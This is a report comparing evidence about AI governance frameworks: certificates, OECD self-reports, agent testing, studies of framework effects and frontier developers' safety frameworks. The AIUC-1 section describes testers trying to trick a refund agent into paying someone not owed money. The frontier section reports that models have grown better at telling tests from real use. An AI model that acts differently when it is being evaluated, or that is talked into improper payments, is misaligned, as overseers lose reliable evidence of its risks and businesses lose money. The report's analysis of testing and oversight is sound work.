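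The certificate is good evidence that IBM has policies, responsibilities and risk procedures for developing these models, and that an outsider found them to be working. It does not cover IBM's other AI products or what customers build with the models. A bank that builds a loan adviser on Granite needs its own controls and, if it wants one, its own certificate.

IBM also stress-tests the models against real-world threats, signs them digitally so users can check they are authentic, and supports open benchmarks for safety and bias. Gauthier and Leist say these measures go beyond what certification requires. IBM could presumably have earned the certificate without them, and another certified developer may not have taken them.

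IBM claims more than its certificate supports when it recommends Granite as "a trusted foundation" for high-stakes uses such as healthcare. A hospital would want to know how often the model gets a drug dose wrong, and a certificate contains no such figure. ISO/IEC 42006 requires every certificate to state that it does not authorise the holder to label its products, processes or services. The absence of nonconformities means only that the auditors found no unmet requirement in the records and practices they examined.

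### Certificates at the largest developers

Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced a certificate in November 2024 for four services: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. AWS completed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings. Bedrock gives customers access to models from several developers, including Anthropic. The certificate covers how AWS manages the service and gives little evidence of how those other developers trained or tested their models.

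Anthropic received its own certificate in January 2025, according to AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)*. The handbook calls this the first such certificate, but Amazon's has an earlier date. The most important detail is a certificate's scope, which a name and a date don't show. Anthropic's certificate would be much more relevant to severe risks if it covered the training and testing of new models, and not only the products the company sells. Both certificates also predate ISO/IEC 42006, so the first audits could not have followed the final version of that standard.

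Certification bodies must confirm on request whether a certificate is valid, who holds it and what it covers, although the certified client can ask them to limit this information for reasons such as security. Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, also requires them to establish that the person asking has a legitimate interest, according to its *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database*.

### Counting the certificates

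A worldwide count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates is only just becoming possible. The usual source, the ISO Survey, counts management system certificates each year. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) lists the 16 standards covered in the 2024 edition, and ISO/IEC 42001 is not among them. The next edition, which counts certificates valid on 31 December 2025, includes it for the first time, according to *ISO Survey 2025* (2026) by Global ACI, the international association of accreditation bodies.

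The totals that Global ACI highlights, more than 3.28 million certificates and 5.25 million sites, don't show how many certificates are for AI. About 90% of the certificates are for three much older standards, on quality, the environment and workplace safety. The remaining 330,000 or so cover every other standard in the survey, including the AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001. Information security alone had 96,709 certificates in 2024.

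Any figure for AI will also depend on the unit counted, such as certificates or sites. The Indian publishing services company MPS has one certificate for delivery centres in four cities, according to Free Press Journal's *MPS Secures ISO/IEC 42001:2023 AI Management Certification* (2026). The table adds two hypothetical companies.

| Case | Entries in a register | Sites listed | Organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
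| MPS, with one certificate for four centres | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| A group with a separate certificate for each of three subsidiaries, each at one site | 3 | 3 | 1 or 3, depending on whether the group counts as one |
| A firm with one office, whose certificate two accreditation bodies both list | 2 | 2, though only one exists | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 9 | 3 to 5 |

The last case is possible because a certification body can have several accreditations. BSI (2026) announced in March 2026 that it was the first to hold accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from the American, British and Dutch accreditation bodies together. If BSI issued a certificate under two of these accreditations, anyone adding up the accreditation bodies' lists could count the same client twice.

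Publicity can make a single certificate seem to cover many more organisations than it does. Emirates 24/7's *DIFC becomes first financial centre to achieve ISO/IEC 42001:2023 for AI governance* describes a certificate for Dubai's international financial centre as covering an "ecosystem" of more than 10,000 registered companies. Counting these companies as users of the standard on that basis would be a mistake, because a bank registered in the centre may have its own AI systems and staff but no AI management system.

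Registers can also undercount. The International Accreditation Forum and its members set up an online database called CertSearch, and the Forum has a rule about how certification bodies should use it. Johnston (2025), in *IAF Mandatory Document 28 Drives Upload of Over 2.5 Million Certifications*, credits this rule with filling the database. But Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, does not enforce the rule and warns that uploading client data without consent may be unlawful. It also classes ISO/IEC 42001 as a particularly sensitive programme, which means certification bodies must clear publication with both the client and the authorities. German AI certificates could therefore easily be missing from the database.

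Changes in reporting can look like growth. The survey counted 837,978 certificates for ISO 9001, the quality management standard, in 2023 and 1,474,118 in 2024, a rise of 76%, followed by a rise of 9% the next year. Businesses are very unlikely to have adopted a decades-old standard that fast, so most of the jump probably came from the more complete data that CertSearch provided for 2024. The early figures for ISO/IEC 42001 could also combine new certificates with better reporting.

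The survey leaves out unaccredited certificates. The word "certified" on a website doesn't show that an accreditation body supervised the auditor, and a consultant could write a company's AI policy and then sell the company a certificate for it. Some unaccredited auditors may do careful work, but customers can't easily tell which ones do. The survey's count is best understood as a minimum for organisations with some kind of certificate, and it excludes those that follow the standard without seeking one. Many of the Australian organisations that told Fifth Quadrant they had ISO's AI standard in place probably have no certificate.

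### Public reports under the Hiroshima Process

Some companies publicly describe their practices without hiring an auditor. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large democracies, agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through its Hiroshima AI Process. *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024) explains that the G7 then asked the OECD to find a way to monitor how organisations applied the code. The OECD responded with a public questionnaire, which opened in February 2025.

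The original questions in the OECD's reporting system covered how organisations identify risks, secure their information, govern AI and authenticate content, as well as their transparency and safety research, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. In May 2026 the OECD released version 2.0, which has different questions for model developers, application developers and deployers (OECD, 2026). The aim was partly to make reporting easier for small companies.

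Nineteen organisations took part in the first round, in April 2025. By the end of November 2026 the OECD listed 60 reports from 44 organisations, 16 of which had reported in both years. Those 16 included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as well as Fayston Preparatory School in Korea, which presumably uses AI very differently. No organisation from China appeared on the list.

More than 50 organisations had pledged to complete version 2.0 when it came out, but six months later about 20 of them had a new report on the list. Those without one included Amazon, which had reported in 2025, and the French developer Mistral AI. The OECD accepts reports at any time, so theirs may still appear.

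The OECD publishes the answers in full without checking them, and warns that taking part does not certify that an organisation complies with the code. A company that lies in its report still takes some risk, because a regulator, journalist or former employee could contradict its public statement. Such statements can also lead to litigation, as when SolarWinds spent two years in court over a much shorter one.

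Readers can use the reports to compare how two developers describe the same task, such as deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. They can also look for changes in one organisation's answers between 2025 and 2026, allowing for the new questionnaire. They can't rank the developers by safety, because two companies could both report that outsiders try to make their models misbehave before release, even if one paid for two days of this work and the other for two months.

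Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025) reports the OECD's finding that leading developers were taking "significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. The OECD based this finding on the companies' own unverified answers. The finding also can't be turned into an adoption rate, because organisations chose whether to report and nobody has counted how many could have.

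### AIUC-1 and repeated technical tests

AIUC-1 is a certification for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks, such as issuing refunds, with little supervision. It combines an audit of controls with tests of what the system does. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes a joint offering from AIUC, the start-up behind the certification, and the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. It pairs AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant reports on a service company's controls in areas such as security and privacy. The technical tests take place every quarter. Desai runs Schellman, which audited IBM and sells this kind of AI assurance.

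For an agent that issues refunds, the accountant might check that the company limits who can change the agent's instructions and that someone reviews its payments. A tester would instead try to persuade the agent to refund someone who isn't owed money, and could succeed even if the company had passed the accountant's check.

Quarterly tests also suit products that change quickly. A company that updates its agent every month would release two untested versions between quarterly tests, but 11 between annual ones.

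The tests also have limits. If testers make 300 attempts to trick the agent and all of them fail, a standard statistical rule puts the upper limit on the true success rate at about 3/300, or 1%, with 95% confidence. An agent that faces 100,000 similar attempts a year might then make up to 1,000 bad payments. This estimate holds only if real attackers use the same tricks as the testers, and attackers have every reason to look for new ones.

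Desai calls the pairing promising but argues that better methods alone can't make an assessment credible. An evaluator may have helped design the controls it is judging, or may accept a scope that leaves out the main risks. She wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships and state what they excluded. Her firm would benefit if buyers insisted on accredited assessors, but her advice is sound and applies equally to ISO/IEC 42001 certificates.

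### How strong each kind of evidence is

The table lists evidence about safety from weakest to strongest, assuming that the certificate is accredited and the tester is independent.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature or pledge | The organisation made a promise in public | Whether it has done anything since |
| Unchecked self-report | The organisation stands behind a particular description of its practices | Whether the description is true and complete |
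| Certificate | Auditors found a working management system within a stated scope | How the AI systems behave, and everything outside the scope |
| Test result | One version of a system behaved in a certain way on certain tasks | Its behaviour on other tasks, and that of later versions |

The order changes if the only question is whether an organisation has adopted a framework. A certificate is then the best of the four kinds of evidence and a test result is the worst, because a model could pass a demanding test even if its developer had never read ISO/IEC 42001 or any similar document. The order also depends on the detail and scope of the evidence. A self-report that lists the tests, the results and the person who can stop a release may be more useful to a customer than a certificate for a minor product.

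### The objection that certificates attest only to process

ISO/IEC 42001 lets each organisation decide which risks to accept, so a certified company can still sell an unsafe product. For example, a company's policy might be to test its chatbot for dangerous medical advice before release. If the test finds such advice in 5% of answers, a manager can accept the risk under the company's written criteria and put the chatbot on sale. The auditor would then find the policy, the test record and the manager's signature in order. Auditors must also determine whether the organisation has met its objectives for managing AI, but the organisation sets those objectives itself.

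One argument for auditing a developer's processes is that an auditor can check them across very different systems. A fraud detector, a translation tool and a chatbot have no common test score, but an auditor can ask all three developers who assessed the risks, what testing they did and how they responded to bad results. An audit would also expose a company that had a testing policy but never ran the tests. A company with good testing habits is likely to test its next model too, while last year's test results may no longer apply.

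This is a good defence of certificates for ordinary business software, where a buyer may have dozens of suppliers and no means of testing each product. It is much weaker for a system that could cause severe harm, because the buyer or the public needs to know about that particular system. The chatbot company followed its procedure and still released a product that gave dangerous advice. The procedure lacked a limit that the company's own manager could not waive. ISO/IEC 42001 does not set such a limit, so a customer or a regulator would have to. For example, a contract could specify a maximum rate of dangerous answers and require a new test for each version. An auditor could then check that the company ran the tests and held back any version that failed.

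## Whether adopting a framework reduces harm

Suppose companies with a security certificate had half as many breaches as companies without one. The framework behind the certificate might explain the difference, but a company that volunteers for an audit probably has competent security staff already and might have had few breaches anyway. This problem is called selection bias, and it arises when the organisations that choose to adopt a framework differ from the others in ways that also affect the result.

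The bias can also make adopters as a group look worse, because some companies adopt a framework after a recent serious breach or because criminals attack them often. Recorded incidents can rise while actual ones fall, because a company that starts monitoring its network properly will find intrusions it used to miss.

### Three ways to estimate the effect

In this hypothetical example, no company uses the framework in year 1, and some adopt it in year 2. The table gives security incidents per 100 companies.

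| Group | Year 1 | Year 3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 20 | 12 | −8 |
| All non-adopters | 40 | 34 | −6 |
| Non-adopters of similar size, industry and security budget | 24 | 18 | −6 |

In year 3, adopters have 22 fewer incidents per 100 companies than non-adopters. But they already had 20 fewer in year 1, so most of that gap can't be an effect of the framework.

A before-and-after study covers only the adopters, whose incidents fell by 8, or 40%. That fall includes the effects of everything else that happened in those two years, such as software makers fixing flaws in their products, as well as any effect of the framework. The comparison is also misleading if companies tend to adopt after an unusually bad year, since their next year would probably be better anyway.

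A matched comparison pairs each adopter with a similar company that did not adopt. This is fairer, but researchers can match companies only on what they can observe. In year 3, the matched companies had 6 more incidents than the adopters, but they already had 4 more in year 1, perhaps because their managers cared less about security.

A difference-in-differences design compares the change in incidents among adopters with the change among similar non-adopters. Incidents per 100 companies fell by 8 among adopters and by 6 among non-adopters, so the estimated effect is 2 fewer incidents per 100 companies. This method removes the effect of any lasting difference between the groups, even an unmeasured one. It assumes that without the framework, incidents would have changed by the same amount in both groups. That assumption fails if, for example, a new head of security adopts the framework and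 replaces the company's oldest computers in the same month. Researchers can check whether incidents changed by similar amounts in both groups over several earlier years. If they did, the assumption is more believable, but still not proven.

The estimate also depends on whether incidents in both groups tend to fall by the same number or the same percentage. Incidents among similar non-adopters fell by a quarter. If incidents among adopters would also have fallen by a quarter without the framework, adopters would have had 15 incidents, and the framework prevented 3.

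Small reductions in incident rates are hard to detect. If 10% of companies have an incident each year and a framework cuts that to 8%, a study would need about 3,200 companies in each group for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

### Improvements that US agencies reported

None of the agencies in GAO's 2022 review had data like this. GAO asked how many organisations used the Cybersecurity Framework and whether using it had led to improvements. Agencies for two of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, water and government facilities, had identified improvements. Agencies for energy, transport, and food and agriculture had taken first steps to identify them, and agencies for the other 11 sectors had taken none.

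The improvements in government facilities were mostly things that agencies had produced, such as a publication on cyber threats from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and monitoring tools from the Department of Homeland Security. These may be useful, but they don't show that successful attacks fell. In the energy sector, 57 companies and other members answered the Department of Energy's questions about using the framework. Twelve reported improvements in basic security practices, 11 in managing risk and seven in responding to incidents. The department thought it needed more information before drawing conclusions about the sector.

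The water sector has the best figures. The 146 utilities in the Environmental Protection Agency's free assessment programme at first reported carrying out 38% of the listed security activities, which included staff training and drawing up a list of good practices. After two follow-up assessments, they reported carrying out 50%. GAO describes this rise of 12 percentage points as an increase of about 32%, measured relative to the initial 38%.

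This before-and-after study covered utilities that had asked for help and stayed with the programme, so they were probably more interested in security than most. They reported their own progress, and there was no comparison group to show how much they would have improved anyway. The Environmental Protection Agency also gave them advice and an action plan, so the framework's effect can't be separated from the effect of that help.

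Even a perfectly measured rise in controls would not show how many attacks the utilities prevented. Some controls stop common attacks and others do very little, but each activity on the list raises the percentage. A utility could train its staff and write several policies but still leave a pump's control panel open to the internet. The data would support the modest claim that utilities which accepted repeated help reported doing more about security afterwards.

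Five of the nine agencies told GAO that the framework's direct effect was hard to measure. Energy officials said that if a company installs a security tool to follow the framework and the tool stops an attack, the company can't tell whether to credit the framework or the tool. The answer depends on whether the company would have bought the tool without the framework, which a comparison group can help show.

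Health officials had the promising idea of using security scans to compare organisations that used the framework with those that did not. At the time, 192 health organisations were taking part in federal security assessments and scans for known weaknesses. If the scans took place regularly, and the organisations first reported whether they used the framework, officials could track changes in each group. A scan would also be better evidence than an organisation's own rating. The officials had not set a date for the comparison.

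If more utilities applied than its assessors could visit in a year, the Environmental Protection Agency could have used a lottery to decide which went first, then scanned both groups 12 months later. The utilities that had to wait would have been a fair comparison group because they would have been chosen by chance.

### Cyber Essentials and the insurance claims

The UK government's Cyber Essentials scheme should be easier to evaluate, because it asks every organisation for the same basic safeguards, covering firewalls, secure settings, user accounts, protection against malicious software, and prompt security updates. For the basic certificate, an organisation assesses itself and a certification body checks the assessment. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an outsider also tests the organisation's systems. Certificates last a year. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) runs the scheme with the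 Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

The department paid for Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which surveyed 606 organisations that held a certificate or had let one lapse, and 516 that had never had one. Pye Tait considered following organisations from before certification until at least a year afterwards, but compared the two groups instead because this was quicker. It did not try to measure the scheme's effect on the number of successful attacks, which are infrequent and which organisations may not disclose.

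The organisations in the two groups were similar in size and location, partly because Pye Tait weighted the answers, but Pye Tait did not match the groups in detail on anything else. The scheme's operator and certification bodies sent the survey to certified organisations, so those that liked the scheme may have been more likely to respond. In the other group, only 6% of the organisations that Pye Tait telephoned took part.

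Most certificate holders (82%) were confident that the controls had improved their protection against common attacks. But organisations that had never held a certificate were about as confident in their own security. Certificate holders were also more worried about a successful attack, rating their concern at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for the other organisations. Pye Tait Consulting thinks the certificate holders understood the risks better and the others were overconfident. This is plausible, though organisations that worry about attacks may be more likely to seek a certificate.

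Pye Tait also asked certificate holders how far they would have put the controls in place without the scheme. The average answers ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. Taken literally, these answers mean that certification changed little, although people are poor judges of what they would have done. One large company said the scheme had drawn its attention to 500 or 600 machines near the end of their working lives, which nobody would otherwise have been watching.

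The evidence for the controls themselves is better. Pye Tait Consulting cites a 2015 study by Such and colleagues of 200 weaknesses that attackers could exploit over the internet. The controls dealt with 99% of them, compared with none when the controls were absent. A second study in 2019 looked at 20 small and medium-sized companies and found 137 weaknesses that applied to at least one of them. The controls fully dealt with 69% and partly with another 29%. These studies show what the controls can do when a company applies them properly, but not how many certified companies do so all year or how often criminals succeed by other routes, such as tricking an employee into making a payment.

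The figure the government quotes most often comes from insurance claims. Certified organisations can get free cyber insurance with up to £25,000 of cover if they are based in the UK, have an annual turnover below £20 million and certify the whole organisation. According to Pye Tait Consulting, NCSC's 2023 review reported that claims in 2022 were 80% lower among certified organisations than among uncertified ones with the same policy. NCSC later gave a figure of 92%, which came from the provider of the free insurance.

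In the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a minister used the 92% figure to argue that the government could "now prove" the scheme's effectiveness, and a later government press release described the figure as "proving it works". Neither document gives the number of policies or claims in each group. A 92% reduction could mean 1 claim per 1,000 policies instead of 12 or 13, or 1 per 100 instead of 12 or 13, and the second difference would matter far more to a small business.

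Holding the same policy makes the groups more comparable, but it doesn't remove selection bias. A certified company can get the cover free, while an uncertified one presumably bought it, perhaps because it expected to need it. Certified companies may also be more likely to have a second, larger policy and to claim on that instead. Some of the companies Pye Tait Consulting interviewed already had higher cover elsewhere.

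Still, selection could explain the whole gap only if certified organisations would have been about twelve times less likely to claim even without their certificates. If certification halved claims, they would still have had to make 84% fewer claims than the others without it. The technical studies also suggest that the controls block many common attacks, so Cyber Essentials probably does prevent some harm, although the 92% figure is a poor estimate of how much.

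A better study is possible because many organisations certified for reasons other than unusual concern for security. In the survey, 35% gave a requirement in government contracts as their main reason. Researchers could compare suppliers whose contracts began to require a certificate with similar suppliers whose contracts did not, using claims from before and after the change. The sample may be large enough, since the UK government reports that organisations received 38,591 basic certificates in the year to 30 June 2025.

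### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Researchers have had better data on pollution, because US law requires many factories to report their emissions whether or not they belong to a voluntary programme. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox used these reports to study Responsible Care, a voluntary programme that the Chemical Manufacturers Association, a US trade body, began in 1989. A disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people five years earlier, and the American public had lost confidence in the whole chemical industry.

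Like many cybersecurity and AI frameworks, Responsible Care told companies what to manage but not what results to achieve. Its six codes contained more than 100 practices. One required companies to keep reducing waste and emissions, but each company chose by how much. Members assessed themselves every year, and the association had never expelled one for failing to follow the codes.

King and Lenox followed 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. There were 130 participating companies in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The researchers added up each factory's emissions of 246 chemicals, giving more weight to the more toxic ones, and estimated how much a factory of its size and type would normally emit:

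Relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions for the factory's size, industry and year

A positive score meant that a factory was dirtier than its peers. King and Lenox averaged the scores for each company's factories, giving larger factories more weight, and measured improvement by changes in that average.

Participants tended to be larger and better known, but they also polluted more for their size and industry, which is the opposite of the selection bias people usually suspect. All members of the trade association had to take part, and companies with a poor record had more reason to want its protection.

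Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half during the study, with improvements among both members and non-members of Responsible Care. A before-and-after study that ignored non-members would have made the programme look very successful. In the main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members in relative emissions. A second analysis, which removed lasting differences between companies, found no statistically significant effect, but its estimate relied only on companies that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying that the programme slowed its members' improvement, and more confident that it did not speed it up.

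There are other possible explanations for the slower improvement. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. Responsible Care may also have helped non-members, for example by drawing campaigners' attention to them. The industry's overall rate of improvement rose after 1990, almost entirely because of non-members. If the programme caused that rise, a comparison with non-members would miss its main benefit. However, Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) in the Duke Chronicle, a student newspaper.

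### Whether outside audits explain the difference

Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, reached a more favourable result for another environmental programme, the ISO 14001 management standard. They compared more than 3,000 US facilities that the Clean Air Act treats as major sources of pollution, and found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than the others. The result held after they accounted for each facility's earlier emissions and legal record, and tried to correct for its choice to seek certification.

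ISO 14001 sets no limit on emissions, so it can be criticized, like ISO/IEC 42001, for certifying only process. The study suggests that a process standard can still improve results, but ISO/IEC 42001 may not have the same effect on AI, where there is less agreement about what to measure.

ISO 14001 certificates require an outside audit, while Responsible Care relied on self-assessment in the 1990s. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists three problems for programmes like these. The first is adverse selection, in which poor performers join to hide among better ones. An audit before entry could keep them out. The second is moral hazard, in which members relax once they have the benefit of belonging. Repeated audits should make this harder. The third is free riding, in which companies benefit from an industry's better reputation without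 doing any of the work, and auditing members would not affect companies that never join.

The two studies can't prove that audits made the difference, because the programs also differed in other ways. Responsible Care covered one industry and came with membership of a trade association, whereas ISO 14001 is open to any industry and each facility decides whether to pay for a certificate. A manager who expects to cut emissions anyway has more reason to pay. Potoski and Prakash tried to correct for this statistically, but no such correction is perfect.

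The consequences of a bad audit also seem to matter. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body that inspects nuclear power stations and had a good reputation for reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice passed its findings to the government's nuclear regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Under Responsible Care, a chemical company with a poor self-assessment faced, at worst, embarrassment at a meeting with its competitors.

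The chemical industry later changed its programme. In its 2002 reply to the research, quoted by the Duke Chronicle, the industry cited a new management system and a compulsory security programme with outside verification. These changes would allow a much better test of audits, because researchers could compare the same companies' emissions before and after the changes with those of non-members over the same years.

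In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King later said that successful programmes often use outsiders to check compliance. He also thinks effective programmes need pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline their members. On that view, adding an audit to a voluntary framework would help only if a bad result had consequences for the organisation, such as losing a contract or its certificate.

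### A simulation of the AI Risk Management Framework

Studies of AI frameworks don't yet have data comparable to the emissions reports. In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, Simons and Broniatowski (2026) instead used a language model to explore how people in a bank might apply NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. They gave GPT-5.5 the framework's text and told it to answer as one of four people: a senior executive, the executive in charge of a business line, a middle manager, or the person responsible for the AI system.

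Each answer concerned one of two systems for deciding on consumer loans and one of three problems. One system was a conventional model that scores an applicant's risk, and the other was a copilot, a language model that helps staff assess applications and write up their reasons. The problems were a borderline refusal with a weak justification, an apparent disparity affecting a legally protected group, and staff who had come to rely too much on the system. There were five answers for each combination, or 120 in all.

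A language model then scored every answer on whether the proposed work would have "governance value", for example by getting a warning to someone who could act on it, and on whether the work would plausibly make harm less likely or less serious.

| Answers | Governance value | Plausible risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| All 120 | 57 | 22 |
| 60 about the scoring model | 27 | 17 |
| 60 about the copilot | 30 | 5 |

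All 120 answers received full marks for understanding the role and turning the framework into suitable tasks, but getting anyone to act on those tasks was harder. All 30 answers from the senior executive had governance value, compared with 18 from the business executive, six from the middle manager and three from the person responsible for the system. Simons and Broniatowski attribute the difference to authority rather than better reasoning, since an executive can stop a system from being used while a junior employee may only be able to report a problem.

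The copilot was harder to control because much of the risk lay in how staff used it. A bank can change the cut-off on a risk score, but it has more trouble noticing when a loan officer stops reading applications and just accepts the copilot's summary. None of the 20 answers about over-reliance on the copilot received full marks for reducing risk.

Some of these findings partly reflect the scoring rules. Simons and Broniatowski report that every answer that reduced risk also had governance value, but they had defined risk reduction as a further effect of valuable governance. The executives' perfect score also partly reflects the rules, which rewarded a connection to authority, because the prompts gave executives more authority.

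More importantly, the study involved no real banks, employees or borrowers. One run of a language model wrote what a manager might propose, and another judged whether the proposal sounded effective. Real managers might misunderstand the framework, ignore it or find solutions that the model did not. Simons and Broniatowski limit their statistical claims to the simulated answers and recommend testing the method with people and real teams. The 22 answers therefore do not show how often the framework prevents harm, but the study suggests what to look for in a real organisation, such as whether a junior employee's warning ever leads to a change.

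A bank could test whether adopting a framework reduces harm by introducing it in half its lending teams, chosen at random, while all the teams used the same AI copilot. Independent reviewers who didn't know which teams used the framework could then check a sample of loan decisions for errors and unjustified refusals. If the bank also measured how long each team took to correct a known fault, it would learn whether any improvement came from acting on warnings or only from documenting more of them.

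## How frontier AI developers' safety frameworks compare

Frontier safety frameworks directly address some of the severe risks that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework leaves to each user's judgement. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework, and Anthropic a Responsible Scaling Policy. Each company decides when to rewrite its own framework.

### From a named risk to a safeguard

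In a safety framework, a developer first names the severe risks it will track. Most frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on cyber attacks, and on models that act autonomously, according to *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). For each risk, the developer sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it will strengthen its protections. It then tests its models, and if one reaches a threshold, it applies the safeguards the framework requires at that level. If those safeguards aren't ready, the developer may delay the release or stop development.

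Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, produce and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic effects. For such models, Anthropic plans to keep running classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers, and to reward outsiders who find ways around them. It also plans to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy.

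Testing is the hard part of these frameworks. A model may do badly on a test only because the testers asked in the wrong way, so developers try to draw out its full ability, for example by giving it several attempts. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that models have also become better at telling a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added stronger safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon.

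Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is unusually exact. A model reaches it if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. The threshold also applies if AI progress becomes twice as fast as it would be without AI's help and automation is a plausible major cause. Twice as fast means two years of progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies effective scale by 9 (three times the computing power, used three times as efficiently), a doubled year multiplies it by 81. Anthropic still has to judge how fast progress would have been without AI and how much of the increase comes from automation.

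A framework also sets out who makes the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say in most cases. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and the board of directors can reverse their decision. The study comes from SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk.

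### What companies promised in Seoul

Many of these frameworks follow from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies signed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Each company agreed to publish a framework for severe risks that set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and explained how the company would stay below them. It also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not stay below the thresholds. Companies could choose different thresholds.

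Twelve signatories of the commitments had published a framework when Stelling and colleagues did their study: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Six other signatories had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework.

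Adoption is much easier to count here than for the Cybersecurity Framework, because the companies are named and anyone can check whether each has published a safety framework. Of the 18 signatories that Stelling and colleagues name, two-thirds had published one. But the figure covers only companies that chose to sign, and any published framework counts, however little it commits the company to.

### Standards and other outside yardsticks

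Anthropic refers to outside standards mainly for computer security. For its more dangerous thresholds, it recommends that developers reach security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". RAND is an American research organisation, and SL4 is the fourth of five levels it has proposed for protecting model weights from increasingly capable attackers. SL4 is one of the policy's recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic declines to promise that it will meet these alone. An auditor therefore couldn't fail Anthropic under its own policy just for falling short of SL4.

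In October 2024 Anthropic described the security it planned for more capable models. A council of executives would manage risk in line with ISO 27001, an information security standard, and engineers would draw on SLSA, a framework for preventing tampering with software as it is built and distributed. Anthropic (2026) still lists these plans in its log of policy changes, where it labels them non-binding. Both standards could help protect a model from theft, but neither helps assess how dangerous the model is.

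OpenAI's framework calls for independent security audits of models that reach "High" capability, but Stelling and colleagues found no matching detail for the next level, "Critical". They also found that companies describe their security more precisely than their safeguards against misuse, and suggest that this is because security teams can borrow established methods. There is no equally established standard for how well a chatbot should resist attempts to trick it into giving dangerous information, such as an explanation of a nerve agent.

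Some developers judge risk relative to their competitors' models. Google DeepMind assesses dangerous capabilities relative to "widely available" models. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" enable someone to carry out one of the attacks it describes. This avoids pointless restrictions, since withholding a model does little good if people can freely download an equally dangerous one. But it also lets the accepted level of risk rise. If ten releases in a row are each 5% riskier than the riskiest model already on the market, every developer can truthfully claim to have added little risk, yet the tenth model is 63% riskier than the riskiest model at the start.

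### Comparison with frameworks that point to standards

The table compares these company documents with standards-referencing frameworks such as NIST's.

| Question | Standards-referencing framework | Frontier safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the criteria? | Usually a public agency, with industry's help; standards bodies write many of the details | The developer |
| Do firms share them? | Yes, although each firm chooses which outcomes to pursue | No, although many frameworks cover the same kinds of risk |
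| Who checks? | Usually only the user; an auditor if the firm seeks a certificate for a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 | Mostly the developer; a few promise an outside review |
| Who may change them? | The agency or standards body, usually after consultation | The developer, usually with approval from its leaders or board |
| What outcome could an outsider observe? | Breaches, losses, and the results of audits or security scans | Published test results, safeguards on released models, and delayed releases |

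Users of NIST's AI framework can decide how much risk to accept, and so can frontier developers. Developers' frameworks have the advantage of usually naming specific dangers and at least some of the model capabilities that would trigger a response. A company can use NIST's framework without writing down either.

Frontier frameworks are much harder to judge by their results. Security breaches are common enough for researchers to compare how often they happen at companies with and without a framework. But an AI-assisted catastrophe would be so rare that a year without one gives almost no information about which developer has the better framework. Researchers have therefore examined the framework documents instead.

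### SaferAI's scores

Stelling and colleagues assessed the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria, which required 780 separate judgements. They based the criteria on risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Each criterion carries a weight for its importance, and four groups of criteria count equally towards the total:

- Risk identification covers known risks, the search for unknown ones, and the ways in which each could lead to harm.
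- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and the thresholds that follow from this.
- Risk treatment covers safeguards, evidence that they work, and monitoring after release.
- Risk governance covers who decides, who can challenge the decision, and what the company makes public.

A framework could score 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% on each criterion, where 0% meant no mention and 100% meant exemplary treatment. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". Two researchers each initially scored different groups of criteria, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

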